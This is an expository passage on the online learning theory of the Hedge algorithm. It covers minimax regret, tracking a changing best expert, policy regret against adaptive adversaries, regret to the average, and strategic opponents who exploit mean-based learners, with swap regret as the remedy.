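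1. When the lowest-ranked experts are far behind, they no longer matter. The top five must therefore be divided in the way that is best for five experts, so the first and third are together and the second, fourth and fifth are in the other group.
2. When one expert is far ahead of all the others, a fixed division can be optimal only if it groups at most one other expert with the leader. Every expert below the fifth must therefore be in the group without the leader.
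3. Only one division is left. Calder and Drenska show that it fails when three experts share the lead and all the others are tied behind them.

The same result covers adversaries that pick at random among fixed divisions or change the division according to the time left. An optimal adversary must take into account how far apart the experts are, but nobody yet knows how. The comb is still a strong adversary, since Kobzar, Kohn and Wang showed that in long games it does at least as well as one that tosses a separate coin for every expert.

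The exact minimax regret in the randomly stopped game is not known for six or ten experts, but it lies between 0.615/√δ and 0.706/√δ for six and between 0.719/√δ and 0.894/√δ for ten. The adversary that favours one expert first and then alternates forces Hedge with any fixed learning rate to have a regret of at least 0.741/√δ for six experts and 0.897/√δ for ten. Both values exceed the upper bounds on the minimax regret, so some other algorithm has lower worst-case regret than fixed-rate Hedge, although the proven margin for ten experts is under 1%.

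### Two experts and an unknown number of rounds

An adversary that can choose when the game ends is stronger than one that must play a fixed number of rounds. For two experts, Luo and Schapire showed that it can force a regret of at least √(T/π), or 0.564√T, instead of 0.399√T. Hedge with a falling rate guarantees √(t ln 2), or 0.833√t, after every round t. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, found the exact answer, which is

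(γ/2)√t ≈ 0.653√t, with γ ≈ 1.307.

After 1,000 rounds this is 20.7, compared with 26.3 for Hedge.

The constant γ comes from a problem about coin flips. Suppose the adversary tosses a coin in each round to decide which expert loses, and ends the game when the gap first reaches c√t. The learner loses ½ per round on average, so its expected regret is half the expected gap at the end, which is at least c/2 times the average of √t at the stopping time. A larger c makes the regret larger relative to √t, but the adversary has to wait longer for the gap to reach c√t. The argument works for c below γ because the average of √t is finite, but at γ the average becomes infinite.

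The same threshold appears in the optimal algorithm. At round t with gap g, the learner's share on the trailing expert is approximately

½ · [1 − erfi(g/√(2t)) / erfi(γ/√2)],

where erfi(x) is (2/√π) times the integral of e^(z²) from 0 to x. This share is ½ at a tie and reaches 0 when the gap is γ√t, or about 41 after 1,000 rounds. At that gap, Hedge with a falling rate would still have about 10% on the trailing expert.

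Harvey and colleagues prove this guarantee for a learner that plays a weighted mixture of the experts. A learner that draws one expert at random has the same expected regret only if the losses and the stopping time don't depend on its draws. If the adversary can wait for a run of unlucky draws and then end the game, it can force expected regret that grows like √(t log log t), slightly faster than √t.

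Not knowing T raises the minimax regret by 64% for two experts. Harvey and colleagues conjectured that this increase vanishes as the number of experts grows, and Cai and colleagues confirmed it with their algorithm.

### A cap on the best expert's loss

Abernethy, Warmuth and Yellin (2008) solved a game whose length depends on the losses. The learner knows in advance that the best expert will lose at most k in total. *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* points out that the best adversary in this game picks one expert uniformly at random in each round and gives it a loss of 1, as in Luo and Schapire's game.

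For losses of 0 and 1, the value of the game follows from a count of rounds. An expert that has lost more than k can't be the best, so the learner drops it. If each penalty falls on one of the N experts at random, the learner loses 1/N per round on average, however it bets on the remaining experts. If the adversary went on until every expert had lost more than k, the learner would therefore lose 1/N times the expected number of rounds. But the last penalty would break the cap of k on the best expert's loss, and the learner would have its whole stake on that expert, so the value of the game is lower by 1.

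The expected number of rounds is the same as in the coupon collector's problem, where a collector draws random cards until they own k + 1 copies of each of N cards. With ten experts and k = 0, the learner loses about 1.93, the same as Hedge with β = 0 when the experts drop out one at a time. With k = 50, the learner loses about 61.5, so its regret is 11.5. Freund and Schapire's upper bound on Hedge's regret is 17.5 in this case.

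The adversary gains nothing by penalising several experts at once. If it spreads the same penalties over several rounds, the learner moves its stake towards the experts that are about to lose, and so loses more in total.

### Options that share components

Hedge's regret can also be higher than necessary when the options share components. Fan and colleagues' lower bound implies that Hedge's regret is within a factor of √(log d) of the best possible for d components. When the task is to choose 10 out of 1,000 components, another algorithm does better by that full factor, which is about 2.6, ignoring constants.

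The better algorithm is a form of online mirror descent. It keeps one number xᵢ for each component, the probability of including it, and these numbers sum to m, the number of components to choose. After each round it shifts them to reduce the loss just seen, and it pays a price for moving far from their old values. The price is based on the function

Σᵢ (xᵢ² + xᵢ ln xᵢ / m).

Hedge is itself a mirror descent method, and its regret bound comes from the entropy over whole choices. Fan and colleagues' algorithm needs to track only 1,000 numbers.

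Fan and colleagues also show that Hedge's regret grows at the best possible rate when the learner plays several separate expert problems at once, and when it chooses routes through certain kinds of network. In these problems, the adversary can set the losses freely enough to exploit the full number of combinations. Overlap between combinations therefore makes Hedge suboptimal only when it restricts the losses the adversary can set.

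### What Hedge keeps in its favour

Hedge is much easier to run than most alternatives. Each round, it needs one multiplication per expert and a division to turn the weights into shares. For N experts, the exact optimal strategy requires a table whose size grows like Tᴺ. For five experts, the solution of the differential equation contains integrals that the learner would have to evaluate numerically, and for six or more nobody has a formula.

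The gain from the extra work is limited. Hedge's guarantee is 48% above the minimax regret for two experts and 30% above it for five, and this percentage approaches zero as N grows. The guarantee holds for every N and for any losses between 0 and 1, and a learner that doesn't know T can use Hedge with a decreasing learning rate.

An optimal learner minimizes regret against the worst adversary, but it can have more regret than Hedge on easier sequences. Cover's learner, like Luo and Schapire's, has the same regret on every sequence in which exactly one expert loses per round. Over 1,000 rounds, that regret is 12.6. If the same expert loses every round, Hedge with its best fixed rate has a regret of about 9.6.

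In many problems with overlapping options, including choosing a fixed number of components, the learner can compute Hedge's bets without listing the choices. This can make Hedge usable even with 10²³ possible choices, too many to store a weight for each. For routes through a network without cycles, Fan and colleagues prove that mirror descent with a suitable regularizer makes exactly the same bets as Hedge.

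## Low regret with high loss

Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of one fixed expert on the losses that occurred. A learner can therefore have almost no regret and still lose heavily if all the experts are bad, if the best expert changes during the game, or if its own earlier choices caused the high losses.

### When every expert is bad

If every expert loses 0.9 in each of 1,000 rounds, every learner loses 900 and has zero regret. The only remedy is to find better experts. Adding experts raises Hedge's regret bound slowly, because the bound grows with the square root of ln N. Going from ten experts to a thousand raises it from 34 to 59, so the larger set gives a smaller upper bound on total loss if one of the added experts loses at least 25 less than the best of the original ten.

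Reversing the answers of bad experts sometimes produces good ones. Suppose ten forecasters answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong in 900 of 1,000 rounds. Hedge then loses between 900 and 934. If the learner adds ten experts, each always giving the opposite answer to one of the forecasters, its loss is at most 139.

### When the best expert changes

Suppose expert A loses nothing for 500 rounds and then 1 in each of the next 500, while B does the reverse. Let s(d) = 1/(e^(ηd) + 1) be Hedge's share on an expert that trails by d. In the first half B trails by 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 499, and the learner loses

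s(0) + s(1) + … + s(499).

In the second half A's lead shrinks from 500 to 1, and the learner loses its share on A:

(1 − s(500)) + (1 − s(499)) + … + (1 − s(1)).

Most terms cancel when the two sums are added, leaving a total loss of 500 + ½ − s(500). If Hedge has put nearly all its weight on A by the halfway point, s(500) is practically zero and the learner loses about 500.5. For any fixed learning rate, the total lies between 500 and 500.5. A learner that bet on A for the first half and then switched to B would have lost nothing.

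Each expert loses 500 over the game, so Hedge's regret is at most ½. With η = 0.0745, the best fixed rate for 1,000 rounds, Hedge loses about 9.6 in the first half and 490.9 in the second. It reacts so late because its weights depend only on cumulative losses. After A has lost 250 rounds in a row, it is still 250 ahead of B, and Hedge still has nearly all its weight on A.

Tuning the learning rate does not help much, because Hedge with a fixed rate never has negative regret, meaning its loss is never below that of the best fixed expert. Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi show in *Best-case lower bounds in online learning* that with the falling rate 2√(ln N / t), regret is never below −½√(T ln N), which is about −13 for two experts and 1,000 rounds.

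To see why, let

F = −(1/η) ln Σᵢ e^(−ηLᵢ),

a smoothed version of the lowest cumulative loss, which always lies between L* − (ln N)/η and L*. In each round the learner loses at least as much as F rises at the current rate. If the rate drops between rounds, F drops too, but the learner gets nothing back. Its total loss is therefore at least the final F minus the initial F, which is at least

L* − (ln N)/η_T + (ln N)/η₁.

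With this falling rate, (ln N)/η_T is ½√(T ln N).

So if a changing sequence of experts beats the best fixed one by much more than √T, Hedge cannot match its loss. In the two-halves game, the falling rate brings the learner's loss down only to about 488.5, but the learner's regret is close to the lowest possible for two experts, losses of 0 or 1 and the rate 1/√t. Guzmán and colleagues found that the sequence with the lowest regret in this setting is the two-halves game with two idle rounds in the middle.

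The doubling trick does far better because it happens to restart at round 512, 11 rounds after the experts change places. The learner loses about 36 in the whole game. Discarding everything the learner has learned is usually a handicap, but here the old information was misleading.

### Fixed share

A learner can prepare for such changes. In *Tracking the Best Expert*, Herbster and Warmuth (1998) divide the game into segments and compare the learner with the best expert in each segment. Their fixed-share algorithm adds one step to Hedge. After multiplying the weights and rescaling them to sum to 1, the learner takes a fraction α of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all N experts. No weight can then fall below α/N, so an expert that has done badly for a long time can regain weight quickly once it starts doing well.

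The extra step is equivalent to running ordinary Hedge on all Nᵀ sequences of experts. With equal starting weights, that comparison gave a useless bound. Fixed share gives larger starting weights to sequences that rarely change. It is as if someone drew the first expert at random and then, before each later round, kept the same expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise drew again. A sequence with k switches has a starting weight of at least

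(1/N) · (α/N)ᵏ · (1 − α)^(T−1−k).

Putting this into Hedge's bound for unequal starting weights gives

regret ≤ (1/η) · [(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − 1 − k) ln(1/(1 − α))] + ηT/8.

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012) give a different proof of the same bound for exactly this betting game in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*.

For two experts, 1,000 rounds and one switch, the best settings are α ≈ 0.001 and η ≈ 0.273, which give a regret bound of 68. In the two-halves game, the learner loses about 26 and needs 21 rounds after the change to move half of its weight to B.

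This learner does worse than Hedge when the adversary alternates penalties between A and B. It loses about 534, compared with 509 for Hedge at its best fixed rate, because its higher η makes it react more to each loss. The bound also rises quickly with the number of switches allowed, from 178 for ten switches to 444 for a hundred. For comparison, an even split loses only 500 when one of the two experts loses in each round. Part of the increase in the bound is unavoidable. If the adversary flips a coin in each round to decide which expert loses, any learner has an expected regret of 12.6 against the best single expert, but 17.8 against the best expert in each half.

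For mixable losses, such as the square loss, the ηT/8 term disappears and the tracking regret is much smaller. In Herbster and Warmuth's bound, k switches in T rounds then add regret of order k ln N + k ln(T/k), which is roughly the information needed to specify when each switch happens and which expert comes next.

*Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) lowered this part of the bound for games in which the same few experts keep returning to the top. The learner distributes the pooled share according to its own past weights rather than equally, so an expert that did well long ago gets more than one that never did. With a million experts, naming the next one from scratch adds ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 to the bound at each switch. If only two experts ever take turns, each switch adds ln 2 ≈ 0.7 for naming the next one, after a one-time addition for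 finding the pair. The contribution from the timing of the switches is about twice as large, however. Robinson and Herbster's *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* later improved the bounds with an algorithm that takes time proportional to N per round.

### When the losses depend on earlier choices

The losses in the two-halves game don't depend on what the learner does. Regret is harder to interpret against an adaptive adversary, because the losses might have been different had the learner stayed with one expert. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe the usual regret comparison as a peculiar situation in which the adversary reacts to the learner's original choices while the learner secretly plays something else.

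They propose policy regret instead. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the choices x₁ to xₜ, where the learner picks one option in each round. Policy regret is the learner's expected total loss minus

min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y),

the loss it would have had by choosing the same option y in every round, including the adversary's reactions to y. If the adversary is oblivious, the two kinds of regret coincide.

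Their main example is an adversary that penalizes the learner's first choice in every later round. It knows the learner's algorithm, and so which option y the learner is most likely to pick in round 1. Every option has a loss of 0 in that round. From round 2 on, every option has a loss of 1 if the learner's first pick was y, and a loss of 0 otherwise. The options have equal losses in every round, so ordinary regret is zero. But the learner picks y first with probability p ≥ 1/N, so its expected loss is p(T − 1), whereas always picking any other option would have given a loss of 0.

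With ten options and 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 99.9 on average if its first pick is uniformly random and 999 if its first pick is predictable. Some option always has a probability of at least 1/N, so no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. Splitting the stake does not help, because the adversary can set every later loss equal to the share that the learner first put on y.

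*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the same construction to games in which the players' moves also change the state, again with zero ordinary regret.

An algorithm can even keep its ordinary regret low by choosing badly. Arora and colleagues imagine an adversary that always responds to a particular option by giving every option a loss of 1 in the next round. If an algorithm discovers that option and keeps choosing it, its regret stays constant, because every alternative has the same loss.

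*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that it does not. Suppose the learner loses 0.2 if both players cooperate, 0.6 if both defect, 1 if only the opponent defects and 0 if only the learner defects. The opponent cooperates at first and then copies the learner's previous move.

| Learner | Loss over 1,000 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
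|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defects | 599 | 0 | 399 |
| Hedge with η = 0.0745 | About 590 | About 10 | About 390 |

In any single round, defecting is better whatever the opponent does, so Hedge shifts towards defection and the opponent follows. Its regret bound of 18.6 holds throughout. An opponent that pursues its own payoff, instead of only copying, can respond to Hedge in more complex ways.

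### Adversaries with a short memory

A learner can keep its policy regret low if the adversary has bounded memory. An adversary has memory m if the losses it assigns depend only on the learner's current choice and the m choices before it. For example, a commission on every trade has m = 1, because the charge depends only on whether today's stock differs from yesterday's.

Arora and colleagues repair ordinary algorithms for this case by slowing them down. The learner divides the game into batches of τ rounds and sticks to one option within each batch. At the end of the batch it reports the average loss to the underlying algorithm, which treats the whole batch as a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current option, so the losses are the same as if the learner had always played it. Only those first m rounds can mislead the algorithm. If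 R(J) is its ordinary regret bound for J rounds, policy regret is at most

τR(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. For an algorithm whose regret grows like √J, the best batch length is of order T^(1/3), and policy regret grows like T^(2/3).

Applying this to EXP3, the bandit version of Hedge, with two options, m = 1 and a million rounds gives batches of about 47 rounds. The policy regret bound is then about 43,000, or 0.043 per round, while the bound used for EXP3's ordinary regret is about 3,100. Over 1,000 rounds the policy regret bound is about 430, or 0.43 per round, which guarantees very little.

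*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) determines how much policy regret is unavoidable. The table gives its slowest possible growth, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Adversary | Learner sees every option's loss | Learner sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, plus a charge of 1 per switch | √T | T^(2/3) |
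| Bounded memory | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

Their lower bounds let the range of the losses drift slowly over time. The T^(2/3) lower bound on regret for a learner that sees every loss requires an adversary with a memory of at least two rounds.

The lower bound for switching charges uses two options whose losses follow the same random walk, with one shifted up or down by T^(−1/3). A learner that stays with one option sees only a random walk and can't tell whether its option is the better one. It can detect the shift only by switching, and because the shift is small compared with the steps of the walk, this takes about T^(2/3) switches. Each switch costs 1, so the charges add up to about T^(2/3). A learner that switches less often doesn't know which option is better, so its expected loss is about T^(−1/3) per round higher than the better option's, which also adds up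 to about T^(2/3) over T rounds.

Recent work still defines the problem with the same restriction on memory. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary's response depends only on the learner's last m policies, so it stops changing once the learner has played the same policy m times in a row.

### Regret to the average

When an adversary alternates penalties between two experts, Hedge loses more than an even split, which is a modest benchmark. A learner might reasonably want to compete with the best expert without ever falling much behind the experts' average.

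With a fixed learning rate η, keeping regret to the best expert low conflicts with keeping regret to the average low. When one of two experts is perfect, Hedge's regret to that expert is about (ln 2)/η. Under alternating penalties, its regret to the average is about ηT/8. The product of the two is about T(ln 2)/8, or 87 for 1,000 rounds, whatever η is. If η is small enough that Hedge loses at most 1 more than the average under alternating penalties, its regret to a perfect expert is therefore at least about 87.

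Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues prove in *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* that the product of the regret to the best expert and the regret to the average is at least of order T for every algorithm whose shares depend only on the gap between two experts' totals.

1. Suppose B always loses and A never does. Let ρ be the number of rounds the learner needs to put two thirds of its stake on A. It loses at least a third in each of them, so its regret to the best expert is about ρ/3 or more.
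2. In those rounds the share on A rises from at most ½ to ⅔, so at least one of the steps raises it by 1/(6ρ) or more.
3. In a second game the adversary opens the gap to that step, moves back and forth across it for most of the game, and then returns to a tie. Both experts finish level, and each back-and-forth pair costs the learner at least 1/(6ρ) compared with the average. With almost T/2 pairs, its regret to the average is about T/(12ρ).

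The unknown ρ cancels when the two regrets are multiplied, which leaves about T/36.

Adding the even split as one more expert doesn't solve the problem, because Hedge keeps moving the rest of its weight between A and B. Even-Dar and colleagues note that to get constant regret to the average, Hedge would have to start with nearly all its weight on the extra expert and use a learning rate of order 1/T. It would then have regret of order T to the original experts.

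Their algorithm, Phased Aggression, avoids the trade-off by restarting. It starts by putting a fraction 1/R of the weight on any algorithm with a regret bound of R, and the rest on the even split. Whenever the best expert gets 2R ahead of the even split within a phase, the learner doubles the fraction and restarts the algorithm.

During a phase with fraction a, the learner can fall behind the even split by at most aR. If the phase ends because the best expert is 2R ahead of the even split, the underlying algorithm is at least R ahead of it, and the learner has gained at least aR. The gains from completed phases are at least 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the learner can lose at most one more than the sum of these numbers in the current phase. Its regret to the average is therefore at most 1, however long the game lasts.

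Its regret to the best expert is at most 2R(log₂ R + 1). For two experts and 1,000 rounds, with Hedge as the underlying algorithm, this bound is about 194, compared with 18.6 for Hedge alone. Even-Dar and colleagues prove that some increase is necessary, because any algorithm whose regret to the best expert is of order √T has regret of at least order √T to the average. Any other fixed mixture can replace the even split, but no learner can have regret much below √T to two different single experts at once, since it would then have regret that low to the better of the two.

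*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider et al., 2025) adapts Phased Aggression to learners that see only the loss of the option they picked. The adapted algorithm's regret to a chosen mixture is at most 1, and its regret to the best option grows like √T up to logarithms, provided the mixture gives every option a probability of at least some δ > 0. This condition is necessary because a learner that plays one safe option almost all the time learns almost nothing about the others. In rock, paper, scissors, the safe mixture is an even split, which breaks even on average against any opponent. A learner using the algorithm loses at most 1 in expectation, and it can still win an amount proportional to T from an opponent that, for example, plays rock too often.

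### What a stronger yardstick costs

These examples are consistent with Hedge's theorem, but they show that its benchmark can be too weak for some purposes. The natural response is to choose a stronger benchmark and an algorithm designed for it. Fixed share bounds regret when the best expert changes over time, and Phased Aggression keeps regret to the experts' average small, but both have weaker guarantees than Hedge against the best single expert. The learner must also choose its goal before the game, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

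If the losses don't depend on its choices, a learner can postpone part of that decision by running several algorithms at once and using Hedge to divide its weight among them. If the two "experts" are plain Hedge and fixed share, the learner loses at most 18.6 more than the better of them over 1,000 rounds. Its loss in the two-halves game is therefore at most about 45.

This method fails when the losses depend on earlier choices. The learner sees only the losses that result from its own choices, so it cannot tell what fixed share would have lost if used from the start. Grouping rounds into batches solves this problem when the adversary has a short memory. When the adversary has unlimited memory, no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret, because the learner's first choice can affect its losses in every later round.

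## Opponents who know that the learner uses Hedge

A worst-case adversary tries only to maximize the learner's loss or regret. Most real opponents pursue their own goals, as a seller pursues revenue, and some know which algorithm the learner uses. Hedge's regret bound still holds against them, but how well it protects the learner depends on the game. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's total gain beyond the value of the game is at most the learner's regret. In other games, the opponent can gain far more.

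### Zero-sum games

Let M(i, j) be the learner's loss, between 0 and 1, when the learner plays option i and the opponent plays option j. In a zero-sum game this is also the opponent's payoff. If the players choose mixtures P and Q, M(P, Q) is the average loss. The value of the game is

v = min over P of max over Q of M(P, Q),

the smallest loss per round that a learner can guarantee when the opponent sees its mixture first. In rock, paper, scissors, v is ½.

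Freund and Schapire (1996) showed in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* that a Hedge learner's average loss over T rounds exceeds v by at most R/T, where R is its regret bound. Let P* be a mixture that guarantees an average loss of at most v per round. Playing P* in every round would have lost at most vT against any opponent. A mixture's loss is an average over its options, so at least one option would also have lost at most vT. Hedge loses at most R more than that option. In 1,000 rounds of rock, paper, scissors, v is 0.5 and R is 23.4, so the learner loses at most 523.4, or 0.523 per round.

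The learner doesn't have to know M, or even what the opponent's options are. It can also do much better than v against a weak opponent, while a learner that always plays P* may not.

### A proof of the minimax theorem

Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that it makes no difference which player has to reveal its mixture first:

min over P of max over Q of M(P, Q) = max over Q of min over P of M(P, Q).

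The left side is at least as large as the right, because the player who moves second has the advantage. Freund and Schapire prove the reverse inequality by letting Hedge play against an opponent that sees the learner's mixture Pₜ in each round and picks the reply Qₜ that maximizes the learner's loss. Let P̄ and Q̄ be the averages of the two players' mixtures over the game.

1. No reply to P̄ costs more than the average cost of the worst replies to the individual Pₜ, and this average is the learner's loss per round, L/T. The left side of the theorem is therefore at most L/T.
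2. By the regret bound, L/T is at most min over P of M(P, Q̄), plus R/T.
3. That minimum is at most the right side of the theorem, which allows the opponent to choose the best Q.

The left side therefore exceeds the right by at most R/T. Neither side depends on T, and R/T shrinks to zero as T grows, so the two sides are equal.

The proof also gives a way to solve a game approximately, since P̄ and Q̄ each come within R/T of the best guarantee for their player. With 1,000 options for the learner, about 34,500 rounds are enough for an accuracy of 0.01.

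### How much of the regret an opponent can collect

*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) first lets both players act in continuous time, so that Hedge adjusts its weights at every instant. The mixture loss then equals the mix loss, and the learner's total loss depends only on how much the opponent has used each option, not on the order. The opponent therefore earns the same from any plan as from playing its average throughout, so the best plan is one fixed mixture.

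If the learner has N options, an opponent who plays a fixed mixture earns at most (ln N)/η above the value of the game. If that mixture is optimal, and k of the learner's options are equally good against it while the rest are worse, the opponent earns about ln(N/k)/η above the value in a long game. The opponent gains this because the learner starts without knowing which options are best, and the gain is close to the maximum when the learner has only one best reply.

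Because play happens in separate rounds, the opponent can also exploit the learner's reaction to losses. Assos and colleagues prove that, for payoffs between −1 and 1, this adds at most ηT/2 to the opponent's total payoff. That equals the reaction term in the Hoeffding bound for losses with a range of 2. In matching pennies, where the opponent wins if the two coins match, the opponent gets almost all of this extra payoff by alternating heads and tails, the same rotation that works under a penalty budget.

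Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, found that an opponent can make gains of order 1/η and ηT against a family of learners that includes Hedge. Some games, such as rock, paper, scissors, allow only gains of order ηT. There, all the learner's options are equally good against an even split, so a fixed optimal mixture gains nothing and the opponent has to alternate. Alternation works in most games with random payoffs. The learner does best with η of order 1/√T, which leaves the opponent a gain of order √T. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, the gain is still of order √T when random errors with mean zero disturb the learner's scores and its learning rate falls like 1/√t. The gain per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

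### Committing to a mixture

When the players' interests are not opposed, the natural benchmark for the opponent is its commitment payoff V, which game theorists call the Stackelberg value. V is the most the opponent could earn in one round if it announced a mixed strategy and the learner then chose its best reply, with ties broken in the opponent's favor.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that an opponent can earn almost V per round against any learner with low regret. The opponent doesn't have to announce anything, because repeated play has the same effect. It shifts its best commitment mixture slightly, so that the reply it wants is better for the learner than every other reply by at least some margin g. Each round in which the learner plays another reply adds at least g to its regret, so on average there are at most R/g such rounds.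 The shift slightly lowers the opponent's payoff in every round, but it can be as small as the opponent likes if the game is long enough. The proof assumes that none of the learner's options is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of the others does at least as well against everything the opponent can play.

So far the learner has nothing to complain about, since it ends up playing a best reply. But V is not always the limit.

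### Mean-based learners

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) call a learner γ-mean-based if it plays an option with probability at most γ whenever that option's cumulative payoff is more than γT behind another's. A learner is mean-based if γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Such a learner almost never plays an option with a clearly worse past average, even if that option has done well lately.

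Hedge is mean-based. It gives an option that trails by d a share of at most e^(−ηd), so the share is below e^(−ηγT) when d exceeds γT. With γ = ln(ηT)/(ηT), this bound equals 1/(ηT), which is less than γ once ηT exceeds e. For three options, payoffs between 0 and 1 and the best fixed rate, γ is about 0.048 in a game of 1,000 rounds and 0.0027 in a game of a million. Braverman and colleagues prove that EXP3 is also mean-based, as is a version of follow the leader that adds random noise to the totals.

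An opponent can therefore predict a mean-based learner from the cumulative payoffs alone, and it can influence those payoffs.

### A game in which steering pays

Deng and colleagues give a small game in which the opponent earns much more than V. Each cell below lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
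| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

(Their version has a quantity that shrinks with T in place of 0.1.)

The opponent's commitment payoff is 0. If the opponent plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Bottom at most half the time, it can't expect more than 0 from any column. The opponent does well only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but a learner who expects Bottom prefers Middle.

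The opponent does better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. During the first half, Left gains the learner 0.1 per round, Right stays at 0 and Middle loses 1. The learner settles on Left, and the opponent earns roughly nothing. In the second half, Left loses 1 per round and soon falls behind Right. Middle now gains 1 per round, but it must recover its losses from the first half and catches up with Right only at the very end. After Left falls behind and before Middle catches up, the learner plays Right and the opponent earns 2 per round.

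Over 10,000 rounds against Hedge with its best fixed rate (η ≈ 0.0148 for payoffs from −1 to 1), the opponent earns about 7,850. It loses about 960 in the first half, while the learner's weights are still settling, and gains about 8,810 in the second. In longer games, and with a smaller number in place of 0.1, the opponent's average payoff approaches 1 per round.

Hedge's regret in this game is only about 28, well below the bound of 148. Middle and Right both finish with a total of exactly 0 and Left with −4,500, so no single option would have done noticeably better than Hedge. The regret bound does not constrain the opponent's payoff.

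### Selling to a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In their example, the buyer's value is ¼ with probability ½, and ½ or 1 with probability ¼ each, drawn anew each round. The average value is ½. A seller who posts a fixed price can earn at most ¼ per round on average, which prices of ¼, ½ and 1 all achieve.

The buyer runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each value and bids either 0, which gets nothing, or 1, which gets the item. The seller gives the item away during the first half of the game and charges 1 for it during the second half.

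- With a value of 1, the buyer never loses by bidding 1 and buys throughout.
- With a value of ½, it gains ½ per round in the first half and loses ½ per round in the second. The total for bidding 1 returns to zero only in the last round, so it also buys throughout.
- With a value of ¼, it gains ¼ and then loses ¾ per round, so it stops buying after two thirds of the game.

The seller collects 1 per round from round T/2 to round 2T/3, and then 1 in half of the remaining rounds. The total is T/3, compared with T/4 from a fixed price.

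By offering more bids, the seller can bring its revenue as close as it likes to T/2, the buyer's entire value. Each bid is attractive for a while and overpriced later, and the seller times these periods so that the buyer purchases in every round and ends with almost no surplus. The same auction works for every distribution of values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

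The seller can extract the full surplus only by luring the buyer into bidding above its value. A buyer that never considers such bids keeps more of the surplus, but the seller can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring by setting a minimum bid that falls over time. In the example, the seller earns 7T/24 with a falling minimum, compared with T/4 from a fixed price and T/3 from the free-then-expensive auction.

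Braverman and colleagues point out that the buyer doesn't know the seller's plan, so it can't tell whether it should stop paying 1 for something worth ½ or wait for prices to fall again. A learner that reacted to every run of losses would do badly in other games. With a value of ½, the buyer would have done better by copying how it plays with a value of ¼, when it stops buying at round 2T/3. The paper's remedy is an algorithm that has low regret to imitating its own play at any lower value, with a proof that no seller can earn noticeably more from it than from the best fixed price.

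### Swap regret

The remedy for general games is similar. Ordinary regret measures how much more the learner would have gained by playing one option throughout. Swap regret measures how much more it would have gained by replacing each option with a different one, for example by playing Middle whenever it played Right and leaving everything else unchanged. In the game with Top and Bottom, this one replacement would have increased Hedge's total payoff by about 4,000 over 10,000 rounds, because Middle had a payoff of 1 in most of the rounds in which Hedge played Right.

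Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't earn noticeably more than V per round from a learner with low swap regret. The proof groups the rounds by the option the learner played. In the group for option b, the opponent's average mixture is some α. If another option were clearly better than b against α, switching to it throughout the group would have raised the learner's payoff, and the learner would have high swap regret. So b must be close to a best reply to α, and the opponent's average payoff in the group is about what it would get by committing to α, which is at most V. The same is true of every group.

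In the two-phase game, the opponent almost always played Bottom in the rounds where the learner played Right. Right is a bad reply to Bottom, which is how the opponent could earn 2.

When the learner has only two options, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret. The learner can swap in only three ways: always play the first option, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two swaps, so it can't be large when ordinary regret is low. Hedge is therefore safe from this kind of steering in any game where it has two options.

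With more options it needs a modification by Blum and Mansour, one of the results that Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, reviews for economists. The learner runs N copies of Hedge, one for each option, and copy i proposes a mixture qᵢ. The learner then chooses a bet p that satisfies

p = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ,

which is always possible. Drawing an option from p is then the same as drawing a copy with the probabilities in p and following its proposal. After the round, copy i receives the losses multiplied by pᵢ, its share of the responsibility. Its regret limits what the learner could have gained by replacing option i, so the swap regret is at most N times Hedge's ordinary bound. For three options, 10,000 rounds and payoffs from −1 to 1, that is about 445, a ninth of the swap regret that plain Hedge suffers in the two-phase game.

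Assos and colleagues (2024) credit Mansour and co-authors with showing that only learners with low swap regret limit every opponent to V. Games with private information, such as a buyer's value, require a stronger condition.

A learner's low swap regret can also help an opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs. Such an opponent has to experiment to find its best commitment, and a mean-based learner responds slowly to each experiment because its next choice depends on its whole history. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs games in which the search takes exponentially many rounds against a mean-based learner but only polynomially many against one with low swap regret.

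### Computing the best play against Hedge

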